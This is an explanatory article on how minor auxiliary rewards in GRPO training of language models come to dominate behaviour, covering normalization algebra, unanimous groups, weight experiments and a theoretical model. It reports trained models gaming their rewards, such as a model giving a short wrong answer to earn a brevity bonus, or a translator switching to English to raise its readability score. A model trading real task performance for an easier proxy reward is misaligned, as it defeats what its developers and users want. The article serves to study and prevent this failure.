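# How minor auxiliary rewards come to dominate the behaviour of trained language models

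## Primary and auxiliary rewards in language model training

Developers of large language models often finish a model's training with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The main part of the score is the primary reward, which measures how well the model does what the developers want it to learn, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code that passes its tests. Many developers add auxiliary rewards, usually with less weight, for secondary properties such as brevity, a required layout, a particular tone or fast-running code. Sometimes an auxiliary reward changes the model far more than developers would expect from its weight. In the worst cases, called takeovers, the model shows the secondary property in almost all its answers while its performance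 on the task falls.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and asked each for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. The version rewarded only for correctness replaced 46 with 4 (because 46 − 42 = 4), used Euler's theorem to handle the large exponent, and reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). The version also rewarded for any response under 200 tokens wrote only `Answer: \boxed{1}`, which is eight tokens long and wrong.

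A short, correct response to this problem would have earned both rewards. Since 4³ = 64 leaves remainder 1 and 925 = 3 × 308 + 1, the answer is 4, which can be explained in a few dozen tokens. Even the long solution exceeded the limit by only six tokens. The two rewards had equal weight in this run, so the brevity reward was not nominally minor. But when Li and colleagues cut its weight to a tenth of the total, the model's responses still shrank to an average of 40 tokens, compared with 328 without a brevity reward.

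### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(*y* | *x*) to every possible response *y* to a prompt *x*. The model produces a response one token at a time, assigning a probability to each candidate for the next token. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to the tokens in it.

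In each training step, the current model generates several responses to each prompt in a batch, and a reward function gives every response a numerical score. For mathematics, the function may compare the final answer with a stored one, and for code it may run a set of tests. Where quality is a matter of taste, developers use a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, which sets how strongly the update will raise or lower the probability of that response, and adjusts the model's parameters.

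Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the update rules of many training methods in one common form. For every token there is a direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely, and each method multiplies that direction by a coefficient. In pretraining the coefficient is 1 for every token, so the model learns to imitate its training text. In reinforcement learning the coefficient varies in size and sign, and a negative coefficient makes the token less likely. The model needs no example solutions because it learns only from its own samples and their scores, and the updated model generates the next batch of samples.

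A raw reward makes a poor coefficient. A correct answer to a problem that the model always solves carries no news, while a correct answer to one it almost never solves is worth a great deal. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), handles this with a second network that predicts the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind most of the cases discussed here, drops the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, often eight, and compares them with one another. If the responses earn rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the advantage of response *i* is

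A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. This is group normalization. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style overview, explains both parts: the group mean estimates the reward that the policy can expect on this prompt, and the division puts prompts with different ranges of reward on a common scale.

Auxiliary rewards usually enter before this calculation, through a weighted sum:

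R = R_P + w · R_A

Here R_P is the primary reward, R_A is the auxiliary reward, and *w* is the declared weight, the coefficient the designer chooses. The example is a group of five responses, three right and two wrong. One of the right responses and one of the wrong ones are short. The table gives the advantages first for correctness alone, then with a brevity reward of weight 0.1 added.

| Response | Reward, correctness only | Advantage | Reward with brevity, w = 0.1 | Advantage |
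|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, long | 1 | +0.82 | 1.0 | +0.74 |
| Right, long | 1 | +0.82 | 1.0 | +0.74 |
| Right, short | 1 | +0.82 | 1.1 | +0.95 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | −1.22 | 0.1 | −1.12 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | −1.22 | 0.0 | −1.32 |

With brevity included in the sum, the mean is 0.64 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Being short now adds 0.21 to a response's advantage, and being right adds 2.07, ten times as much. In this group the weight works as the designer intended: the update favours short right answers over long right ones and still pushes down every wrong answer. But this depends on the group containing both successes and failures. When all the responses are right or all are wrong, they differ only in brevity, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight that brevity was given.

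### Why designers add further rewards

A correctness check gives the same reward to a three-line solution as to ten rambling pages that reach the right answer. Developers prefer the shorter solution because every token takes computing time and users have to wait for it. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a length penalty acts as a soft limit that balances accuracy against the number of tokens. The simplest version is a threshold like the one in the opening example, R_A = 1 if the response has fewer than 200 tokens and 0 otherwise. A proportional penalty, R_A = −L / L_max, grows with each token of the length L. A third kind, R_A = −|L − L_target| / L_target, penalizes distance from a target length. Some designs also vary the penalty by problem. The Adaptive Length Penalty, which the survey describes, estimates a problem's difficulty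 from the share of sampled answers that are right, then penalizes length more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Occasionally the designer wants longer outputs. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) added a reward that grew with length because the model's reasoning had collapsed into quick guesses after about 70 steps of GRPO training. The model then produced repetitive nonsense up to the maximum length its context allowed, and accuracy collapsed.

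Format rewards help a grading program find the final answer, which it can do reliably only if the answer always appears in the same place. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) uses a typical format reward, R_A, which is 1 if the response contains a labelled reasoning section and puts its answer after four hash signs, and 0 otherwise. The researchers add this to a correctness reward that is also 0 or 1, so a wrong answer in the right format and a right answer in the wrong format both earn a total of 1. To stop the model from leaving the reasoning section nearly empty, they give the format reward only if that section has at least 100 characters.

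To reward efficiency, Li and colleagues ran each program their model wrote and set R_A = 1 if the slowest test it executed took less than 60 milliseconds.

Style is harder to reduce to a rule. Designers tend to score it between 0 and 1, by counting certain words or using a judge model, and multiply the score by a small number. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about people's emotions, rewards models for using the vocabulary of theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs and feelings to others. It gives this term a weight of 0.1 and describes it as a "gentle stylistic nudge". The more important a component is, the larger the weight it receives. Most designers who write down a weighted sum probably also assume that a component's coefficient measures its influence, but this assumption is often wrong.

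### Added rewards before language models

Adding auxiliary rewards, which researchers call reward shaping, is much older than language models. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early failure. The researchers trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a numerical example of the same mistake. Each step carries a penalty of 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore earns a net +2 and a step back −1, so an agent that goes back and forth gains 1 on every round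 trip. It can repeat this indefinitely and collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses avoid this. Give every state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number for how promising the state is, and pay for a move from *s* to *s′* the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. In Klassen's example, with γ = 1 and a potential that rises by 3 per step, a step forward still nets +2 but a step back now costs 4. The round trip loses 2, just as it did before anyone added a bonus. The general proof is short. The bonus lowers the long-run value of every action available in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the action that was best remains best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: a bonus of any other form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the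 designer knows something further about the environment.

That guarantee is little help to someone who wants shorter answers. A language model's response to a prompt can be treated as a single action that ends the episode, and the end state has a potential of zero by convention. A potential-based bonus is then the same for every response to the prompt, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. A brevity reward has to differ between responses, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and only its weight keeps it subordinate to the primary reward.

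In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied, among other questions, what happens when parts of a reward are weighted wrongly. A misweighted reward covers the same aims as the true reward but gets their relative importance wrong. For example, if a traffic controller should keep both commute time and acceleration low, a misweighted reward might penalize acceleration too lightly. The researchers built nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments and trained agents of increasing size on them. Four of the rewards were misweighted, and only one of those, which penalized lane changes too lightly, lowered the true reward as the agents grew. The other five measured the wrong quantity or covered only part of the system, and four of them also lowered the true reward. Longer training revealed a problem with a second misweighted reward, which penalized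 jerky movement too lightly in the Atari game Riverraid. The agent's true reward first rose and then fell.

That evidence suggests that a somewhat wrong weight is often tolerable. However, none of these agents was a language model or learned by GRPO. Li and colleagues also distinguish the failure they describe from cases where a reward is faulty. In their account, each reward can be legitimate, and the harm comes from how the designer combines them.

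### Three meanings of "small"

A developer who calls an auxiliary reward small may be referring to its declared weight, its share of the training update, or its share of the change in the model's behaviour, and these can differ greatly.

The declared weight is the only weight that the designer sets directly. It is part of the reward formula and stays fixed through training unless someone changes it.

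The auxiliary reward's share of the update is how much of the difference between advantages comes from it. In the table above, this is about a tenth of the share for correctness, in line with the weight. The share is zero if every response in a group receives the same extra amount C, whatever the size of C. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves this in two lines. The mean rises by C and the standard deviation does not change, so the advantages are exactly those of the primary reward alone. A low weight does not guarantee a low share. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) points out that a bounded auxiliary term can be too small to reverse the order of any two answer-level rewards and still produce advantages of ordinary size, because GRPO normalizes the combined reward inside each group. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that the other terms in the sum can also give a correct response a negative advantage,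 in which case the update makes that response less likely.

Advantages alone do not determine how the parameters change. According to *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, the change also depends on the model's gradients and on constraints in the algorithm, such as clipping and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Clipping limits how much one update can gain from changing a response's probability.

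The share of the change in behaviour concerns what users see, which is how the trained model's responses differ from those it would have given without the auxiliary reward. It need not match the share of the update at any given moment. Suppose a model learns a required layout within the first few dozen steps and uses it in every response afterwards. The format reward has changed the layout of everything the model writes, but it is now constant within each group and contributes nothing to the update. This change is complete and may be entirely harmless. With the brevity reward at a tenth of the total, Qwen3-1.7B also changed thoroughly, but its responses lost their solutions as they got shorter. Both rewards might look modest in a configuration file, and a developer could not tell from the declared weight alone which outcome to expect.

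## How group normalization cancels a reward's weight

When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, normalization cancels the weight almost completely, so a length reward with a weight of 0.01 produces nearly the same advantages as one with a weight of 1. The influence of a small reward therefore depends on how often such groups occur, which no coefficient in the reward formula controls.

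### The derivation

An appendix to *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* contains the algebra. Take a unanimous group, and let C be the primary reward that all its responses share. Response *i* also has an auxiliary score b_i, which counts with the declared weight w. Its total reward is

R_i = C + w·b_i

The mean reward of the group is C + w·b̄, where b̄ is the mean auxiliary score. Subtracting the mean removes C:

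R_i − R̄ = w(b_i − b̄)

The constant C does not affect the standard deviation either. If the auxiliary scores have standard deviation s_b, the total rewards have standard deviation w·s_b. Implementations usually add a very small number ε to the denominator, here 10⁻⁶, so that the program never divides by zero. The advantage is then

A_i = w(b_i − b̄) / (w·s_b + ε) = (b_i − b̄) / (s_b + ε/w)

Dividing the top and bottom by w gives the second form, where the weight appears only in ε/w. With s_b = 0.3 and w = 0.1, that term is 0.00001, which is negligible. At w = 0.001, the advantages keep 99.7% of their full size. The designer would have to lower the weight to 0.00001 to shrink them by a quarter. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, had earlier derived the same cancellation for groups of correct answers that differ only in length.

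With several auxiliary rewards, normalization cancels only their common scale. In a unanimous group, a length reward of weight 0.02 and a format reward of weight 0.01 have the same effect as rewards of weight 2 and 1. The weights still make length matter twice as much as format, but lowering both in proportion does not reduce their influence in such a group.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* shows why bounding the auxiliary reward does not help. The primary reward was +1 for the most common answer in the group and −1 for any other. The auxiliary score applied only to responses that agreed with the majority, and ranked them by patterns in the model's own uncertainty. The researchers kept this score between −0.5 and 0.5 and gave it a weight of 0.1, so it could change a reward by at most 0.05. Every majority response therefore scored at least 0.95, while the others scored −1. But when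 all eight responses agreed, their rewards lay between 0.95 and 1.05, and dividing by their standard deviation gave the advantages a standard deviation of about 1. Without the auxiliary term, all eight advantages would have been zero.

This can be useful. Training Qwen3-1.7B with that auxiliary reward raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks by about two percentage points compared with the same training without it. The cancellation determines how strongly the update favours a high auxiliary score, and whether this helps depends on what the score measures.

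### Examples with eight responses

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, consider eight correct responses, one of which scores lower than the others on an auxiliary reward. Let d be the difference. The mean lies d/8 below the seven higher rewards, so the low response is 7d/8 below the mean. The squared deviations add up to 7d²/8, and dividing by n − 1 = 7 gives a variance of d²/8. The low response gets the advantage

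A = −(7d/8) / (d/√8) = −7/√8 ≈ −2.47

The difference d has dropped out, so the result is the same whether d is 0.01 because the response is a few tokens too long, 0.5 because it is enormously long, or 1 because it is wrong and the other seven are right.

| Group of eight responses | Reward of the odd one, compared with the rest | Its advantage | Advantage of each other response |
|---|---|---|---|
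| All right, one slightly too long | −0.01 | −2.47 | +0.35 |
| All right, one far too long | −0.5 | −2.47 | +0.35 |
| Seven right, one wrong | −1 | −2.47 | +0.35 |
| All wrong, one short enough for a brevity reward of weight 0.1 | +0.1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| Seven wrong, one right | +1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |

In a group of n responses, no advantage can be further from zero than (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.47 for a group of eight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) uses this limit to interpret training logs. A correct response that is a few tokens longer than seven equally long correct ones gets the largest possible penalty, −2.47. If all eight responses are wrong and one is shorter than the other seven, which are equally long, the short one gets the same encouragement as a single correct solution would.

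These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1, while the table of five responses in the previous section used the population version, which divides by n. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, derive a short formula for the population version when rewards take only two values. If n⁺ responses earn the higher reward and n⁻ earn the lower one, each higher-reward response gets an advantage of +√(n⁻/n⁺) and each lower-reward response gets −√(n⁺/n⁻). The lone low response, with n⁺ = 7 and n⁻ = 1, therefore gets −√7 ≈ −2.65. The formula uses only the counts, so the gap between the two rewards again makes no difference.

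In a group with four right answers, four wrong ones and no auxiliary reward, each wrong answer gets −0.94. In another group, a correct response that is slightly too long can get −2.47, more than twice that penalty. Leng and colleagues train with a variant that normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. Under this variant, if four right answers earn the full auxiliary reward and four wrong ones earn none, each wrong answer gets −1.87, which is still a smaller penalty than the 2.47 for the slightly long response.

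The same auxiliary reward has almost no influence when the group contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose a length term has a weight of 0.05, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and length is unrelated to correctness. The term contributes a standard deviation of 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 to the total reward, which is a variance of 0.000225. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, correctness contributes a variance of 0.286, so length explains less than 0.1% of the variance in the advantages. With seven right answers and one wrong, correctness contributes 0.125, and length explains about 0.2%. If all eight answers are right, length explains all of the variance.

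The jump makes the effect hard to anticipate from a few sample calculations. A developer who tests the reward formula on ordinary mixed groups, like the one in the previous section, will find that the weight works as intended. The auxiliary reward determines the advantages in groups where the primary reward alone would have produced no update, and developers are least likely to check those groups.

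### How often groups are unanimous

In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) counted how often this happens on 3,000 mathematics problems from one collection. They sampled eight attempts at each problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters. The model solved 56.8% of the problems on all eight attempts and 17.4% on none. The remaining quarter or so had both right and wrong answers.

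From these counts, a small length reward could determine roughly 74% of the training signal, measured by the total of squared normalized advantages. In any group whose rewards vary, these squares add up to n − 1, because the division sets the variance of the advantages to 1. Each such group of eight has a total of 7, whether its rewards differ by 1 or by 0.001. If a length term applies to every response, it alone determines the advantages in the unanimous groups, which make up 74% of the pool, whatever its weight.

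The estimate is illustrative. It assumes that lengths vary in every unanimous group, that ε is negligible, and that the training program keeps unanimous groups and counts all groups equally. It also ignores the influence of length in mixed groups. Its main limitation is that squared advantages do not measure how far the parameters move.

The estimate depends on the design of the length reward. If only correct answers can earn it, the groups with eight wrong answers have equal rewards and drop out. The groups with eight right answers remain, and they make up 69% of the groups with any variation. Using a single token limit for all problems leaves out more groups. When Jayabahu and Adeleke scored the pool this way, about 52% of the groups gave all eight attempts the same score. Correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones, so one limit was usually too loose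 or too strict to separate the attempts. With a separate limit for each problem, only about 1% of the groups did, so a better-designed length reward affects more of the unanimous groups.

The number of unanimous groups also depends on the choice of problems. The researchers describe their pool as skewed towards easy problems, which developers often remove before training. Leng and colleagues removed problems that the untrained model solved in all eight attempts. Among the mathematics groups that entered their update, 13% were entirely correct in the first 20 steps and 16% in the last 20. Careful selection at the start greatly reduces the number of unanimous groups but cannot eliminate them, because the model learns to solve more of the remaining problems.

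A large share of squared advantages does not guarantee a large change in behaviour either. Jayabahu and Adeleke also trained the model with a plain length penalty and tested it on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. Its reasoning shortened by only 5.9%, from 6,280 to 5,911 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.3%. They describe their advantage as the score minus the group mean and mention no division, so this probably doesn't test the cancellation. They say the effect was small because one number for a 5,000-token response gives the model little information about where it should have stopped.

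### Experiments that vary the weight

If the weight cancels, lowering it should not fix a training run that fails in unanimous groups. Wang tested this prediction with agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and moving it. An agent earned 10 for completing the task and 0 for failing. It also had to predict what it would observe after each action, and earned a small reward when its predictions improved from one step to the next. With a weight of 0.1, this reward could add at most 0.1 to an entire attempt, a hundredth of the reward for success.

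Most early attempts failed, so many groups contained only failures. Wang ran the training with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in all-failure groups were between 7 and 9 at every weight, with no trend. They could exceed 2.47 because the software normalized over every step of four attempts, which is up to 200 values at once. The limit for 200 values is about 14. By the end of training, the three agents completed 1%, 0% and 1% of their tasks, against 49.5% for an agent trained without the prediction reward. In the collapsed runs, the agents predicted almost perfectly but used up all 50 steps. Gradually lowering the weight to zero did not help if the decline had already begun.

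Wang's experiment also shows a limit of the derivation. The agents received a penalty of up to 0.1 for invalid actions, so the prediction reward was not the only thing that varied in an all-failure group. The prediction reward's weight cancels from the formula if that reward varies much more than the penalty. If the two vary about equally, the weight still affects the balance between them. Runs with the penalty but without the prediction reward never collapsed, so the prediction reward was probably responsible for the collapse.

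Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, report a similar pattern for length. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with groups of 16, a brevity bonus of weight 0.3 for correct answers, and a length term of varying weight for wrong ones. The untrained model scored 88.8% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, but accuracy ended between 62% and 66% in the runs with length-term weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. The run with the smallest weight collapsed first, around step 600, and the one with the largest last, around step 1,000.

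That sequence fits the cancellation, since a weight that cancels should not determine the timing. But it is weaker evidence than Wang's, because one of the two runs with no length term for wrong answers also collapsed, to 59.6%. The published formula also subtracts a multiple of 1 − L/L_max from wrong answers, which penalizes short ones more than long ones, while the paper's analysis assumes that the penalty grows with length. As the lengths in an all-wrong group converge, the advantages keep their full size even though the differences in length that produce them become trivial. Lee and colleagues write that the advantages become infinitely large, but none can exceed (n − 1)/√n in size, which is 3.75 in a group of 16.

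In other experiments the weight clearly mattered. Chang and colleagues penalized the tokens a model writes after it has settled on an answer, and compared two penalties over 250 steps of GRPO. The lighter penalty gave 4.0% better accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length. The heavier one was 0.0005 per token, and the model at first wrote about 1,400 redundant tokens per response, so the heavier penalty averaged about 0.7 of the reward for a correct answer and the lighter one about 0.3. Penalties that large have a large effect in mixed groups, where the weight does not cancel. Chang and colleagues then switched to an algorithm that discards unanimous groups before the update, so that the weight would matter in every remaining group.

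### Mixed groups and the reward that varies more

In mixed groups the weight counts, but only in combination with how much the reward varies. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a theorem that makes this exact. Suppose that the total reward is the sum of several rewards R_1, R_2 and so on, each already multiplied by its weight. Then the correlation between one of them, R_k, and the advantage A is

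Corr(R_k, A) = (σ_k² + X_k) / (σ·σ_k)

Here σ_k is the standard deviation of R_k, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and X_k is the sum of R_k's covariances with the other rewards. A covariance is positive if two rewards tend to be high for the same responses and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

The theorem follows because, within a group, the advantage is the total reward minus a constant, divided by another constant, and neither operation changes a correlation. R_k's correlation with the advantage therefore equals its correlation with the total reward, which is the expression on the right. Ichihara and colleagues state the theorem for an infinitely large group. The same identity holds for a group of eight, with the standard deviations and covariances computed from those eight responses, so the values differ from group to group.

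If the rewards are unrelated, X_k is zero and the correlation is σ_k/σ. Ichihara and colleagues illustrate this with two random rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of √26 ≈ 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, and the second reward explains 96% of the variance in the advantages even though its coefficient is no larger. The calculation above for four right and four wrong answers follows the same rule. In a unanimous group, σ_k is zero for the primary reward, so only the auxiliary reward affects the advantages.

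When rewards conflict, the update can even favour worse responses on average. Suppose that a continuous quality score and an auxiliary reward have equal weight, standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5, and a correlation of −0.5. Then σ_k² is 0.04 for quality and X_k is −0.05, so quality has a negative correlation with the advantage, about −0.11.

Ichihara and colleagues observed a failure of this kind when they trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to translate English into readable Japanese. The reward was an equally weighted sum of BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference, and a readability score that falls when a text uses difficult Japanese words. In similar training with another model, Sarashina, the readability score consistently varied more than BLEURT.

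Llama's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. When asked to translate a passage about technology and working from home, it returned a simplified English version. A judge model not used in training chose the trained model's translations over the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

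The scores for that passage help to explain the failure. The English text scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, the reward meant to measure translation. A Japanese translation by a model trained with another method scored 0.40 and 0.69. Failing to translate at all therefore lowered the BLEURT score by only 0.12 and raised the readability score by 0.59. The rewards were unbalanced despite their equal weights because BLEURT barely distinguished a translation from a paraphrase in the wrong language.

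The same two rewards had different effects on different models. Qwen2.5-3B lost only 0.02 on BLEURT and gained 0.08 in readability, and the judge slightly preferred its translations to those of the untrained model. Sarashina lost 0.04 on BLEURT, yet the judge preferred the trained version 66% of the time. A reward that varies more has more influence on the update, but whether this ruins the output depends on which responses the model produces.

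*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a problem specific to groups that are almost unanimous. When 15 of 16 responses are correct, some correct responses may get a negative advantage just because they are longer than average. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so the 15 correct responses together can only offset the single wrong one, and before any length penalty each scores just 1/16 of a point above the mean. If a correct response's penalty exceeds the group's average penalty by more than 0.0625, its reward falls below the mean and the update makes it less likely. With a penalty of 0.3·L/L_max and a limit of 8,000 tokens, this happens when a correct response is about 1,700 tokens longer than average, provided the group's average penalty equals the penalty for a response of average length.

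In general, the margin that protects a correct answer equals the share of wrong answers in its group, so it shrinks as the model improves. A penalty that is safe at the start of training can therefore outweigh this margin later and discourage correct answers, even if its weight stays the same. The paper that describes this problem sets the penalty so that a correct response of average length keeps an advantage of at least zero. It also discards groups in which every response earns the maximum reward, because in those groups the condition can fail at any weight.

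### Removing the division by the standard deviation

An obvious remedy is to subtract the mean and stop there. A variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO does this, with the advantage

A_i = r_i − mean(r)

Without division by the group's standard deviation, the advantage in a unanimous group is w(b_i − b̄), where w is the auxiliary reward's weight and b_i is the response's auxiliary score. Halving the weight therefore halves the advantage. If all eight answers are right and one scores 0.01 lower for its length, that response gets an advantage of about −0.009, while a lone wrong answer among eight gets −0.875. Dividing by the standard deviation would give both responses nearly the same advantage.

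In the pool of 3,000 problems, removing the division would reduce a length term with a weight of 0.05 and a spread of 0.3 from about 74% of the total of squared advantages to less than 1%. If the weight were 1, the term would still account for more than half. Removing the division lets the designer's weight take effect again, which helps only if that weight is small.

The division also leaves the balance between rewards inside a group unchanged. It multiplies all eight advantages by the same number, so the correlations in Ichihara and colleagues' theorem are the same with and without it. It only changes how much one group counts compared with another. In a unanimous group, the auxiliary reward still explains all of the variance, and nothing in that group counteracts it.

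This lack of a correctness signal affects easy and hard problems differently. If the model solves a problem every time and a length reward shortens its answers, it will probably start to make mistakes at some point. The group then contains both right and wrong answers, so the correctness reward counteracts the shortening. If the model never solves a problem, its answers are already wrong, so shortening them can't lower the correctness reward. The model can stop making the long attempts that might have led to a first correct solution, and the rewards for that problem won't reveal the change.

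Removing the division has had mixed results. In Wang's household tasks, removing it was enough to prevent the collapse. The agent trained with the prediction reward completed 51.6% of its tasks, close to the 52.6% completed by an agent trained with neither the division nor the prediction reward. Keeping the division but discarding all-failure groups also prevented the collapse, but the agent completed only 39.6% of its tasks. Wang attributes the difference partly to lost data, since this method removed 23% to 77% of the samples at each step.

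Leng and colleagues got a less encouraging result in mathematics. They trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing, with a length reward that wrong mathematics answers could not receive. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column is for a run with zero weight on both the length reward and a similar auxiliary reward for writing.

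| Model | GRPO | GRPO without the division | No such auxiliary rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.6 | 40.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 45.7 | 47.6 | 55.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 50.9 | 53.4 | 59.4 |

Removing the division changed the scores by between −0.7 and +2.4 points, and all three models still scored more than six points below the run without those auxiliary rewards. That run used the variant that normalizes each reward separately, so the comparison is imperfect, but the gap is large and similar across models. Under that variant, the weight does not cancel because it multiplies scores that are already normalized. Even so, halving the weight recovered only between a tenth and just over a quarter of the lost points.

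The difference between the two studies probably comes mostly from the weight of the auxiliary reward. Wang's agents earned 10 for success and at most 0.1 for better predictions, so the prediction reward became tiny once nothing magnified it. In the experiments by Leng and colleagues, the correctness and length rewards both ranged from 0 to 1 and had a weight of 1, so removing the division left the length reward at its full size. Correct answers of different lengths still competed with one another in both unanimous and mixed groups.

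The translation experiments also used equal weights, and removing the division helped only some of the models. For Sarashina and Qwen, it brought BLEURT back to 0.67, at or slightly above the level before training. For Llama in Japanese, BLEURT recovered only from 0.60 to 0.63, and readability remained inflated at 0.77. When Llama translated into Chinese, with a different readability measure, the version without the division did worse than ordinary GRPO, scoring 0.60 on BLEURT instead of 0.62. The judge preferred this version to the untrained model only 28.3% of the time.

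Normalization cannot be the whole explanation for such failures. Li and colleagues calculated the expected course of training for a simple policy with three actions. One action mainly earned the primary reward, another mainly earned the auxiliary reward, and the third earned nothing. The two rewards had equal weight, but the auxiliary action earned its reward every time, while the primary action sometimes failed. The policy started with a 45% probability of choosing the primary action and a 5% probability of choosing the auxiliary one. Under ordinary GRPO, Dr. GRPO and an exact calculation of the policy gradient, the primary action became more likely at first, but the auxiliary action eventually replaced it.

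## Why training favours the reward that is easier to earn

The three-action policy at the end of the last section abandoned the primary reward even under an exact policy gradient, which involves no group normalization. A second mechanism caused this, and it arises because a language model generates its own training data. If a behaviour earns reward almost every time, the updates make the model sample it more often, and the next updates reinforce it again. This loop tends to favour the auxiliary reward because almost any attempt at a short answer succeeds, while attempts at a correct solution often fail.

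### How reinforcement compounds

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed the loop in a very small system. An agent meets two situations, has two possible actions, and earns a reward of 1 for the action that fits the situation. Let J be its probability of choosing correctly in one situation. When the agent learns from its own samples, the gradient for that situation is proportional to J(1 − J). This is about 0.01 at J = 0.01 and 0.25 at J = 0.5, so the gradient is about 25 times as large for a half-learned skill as for one the agent has barely begun to learn. In supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right action, the factor is 1 − J, which is largest when the agent performs worst.

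Two skills interfere with each other if they share parameters. In Schaul and colleagues' equations, an agent that succeeds 50% of the time at one skill and 10% at the other gets better at the first and slightly worse at the second, although both earn the same reward. The second skill recovers once the agent has mastered the first, because the agent can have both. A lasting takeover usually happens only when the two behaviours are incompatible. For example, a nine-token answer is too short to include a worked solution.

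Li and colleagues simulated GRPO training with two actions that each earned a reward of equal value on every attempt. In 300 runs, one action started with a probability of 42% and the other with 28%, and the first won every time. In 1,000 runs that started from an exact tie, each action won about half. A head start decides the outcome when both rewards are equally reliable, but a more reliable reward can overcome the other's head start.

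### A model with two rewards

Li and colleagues model a single prompt, to which the policy can respond with one of three actions. The null action earns nothing. The auxiliary action, such as guessing in a few words, always earns the auxiliary reward. The primary action, such as working through the problem, is an attempt to earn the primary reward. The compatibility η is the probability that a response earns both rewards, which Li and colleagues assume is the same for the auxiliary and primary actions. The primary success rate ρ is the probability that the primary action earns the primary reward when it does not earn both. The table gives the probability of each outcome, with the value for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 in brackets.

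| Rewards earned | Auxiliary action | Primary action |
|---|---|---|
| Both | η (0.10) | η (0.10) |
| Primary only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ (0.81) |
| Auxiliary only | 1 − η (0.90) | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) (0.09) |

A function f combines the two rewards into one number, so that f(1,0) is the total for a response that earns only the primary reward and f(0,0) the total for one that earns neither. If f treats the rewards equally, then f(1,0) = f(0,1), and the auxiliary action's expected reward exceeds the primary action's by

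(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

Both actions earn both rewards equally often, so those cases don't affect the difference between them. In the remaining cases, the auxiliary action always earns one reward, while the primary action earns one with probability ρ and otherwise earns none. The primary action therefore earns one reward fewer with probability (1 − η)(1 − ρ). If f is a plain sum, the expected totals in the example are 1.10 for the auxiliary action and 1.01 for the primary action, a gap of 0.09.

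Li and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the auxiliary action to 1 from any starting point. A higher reward never lowers a response's advantage, so the auxiliary action has the highest average advantage and the null action the lowest. Because advantages average to zero over the whole policy, the auxiliary action's average must be positive and the null action's negative, and the null action's probability falls to 0. With only two actions left, the auxiliary action's average advantage is still positive and the primary action's is now negative, so the auxiliary action's probability rises until it has replaced the primary action entirely.

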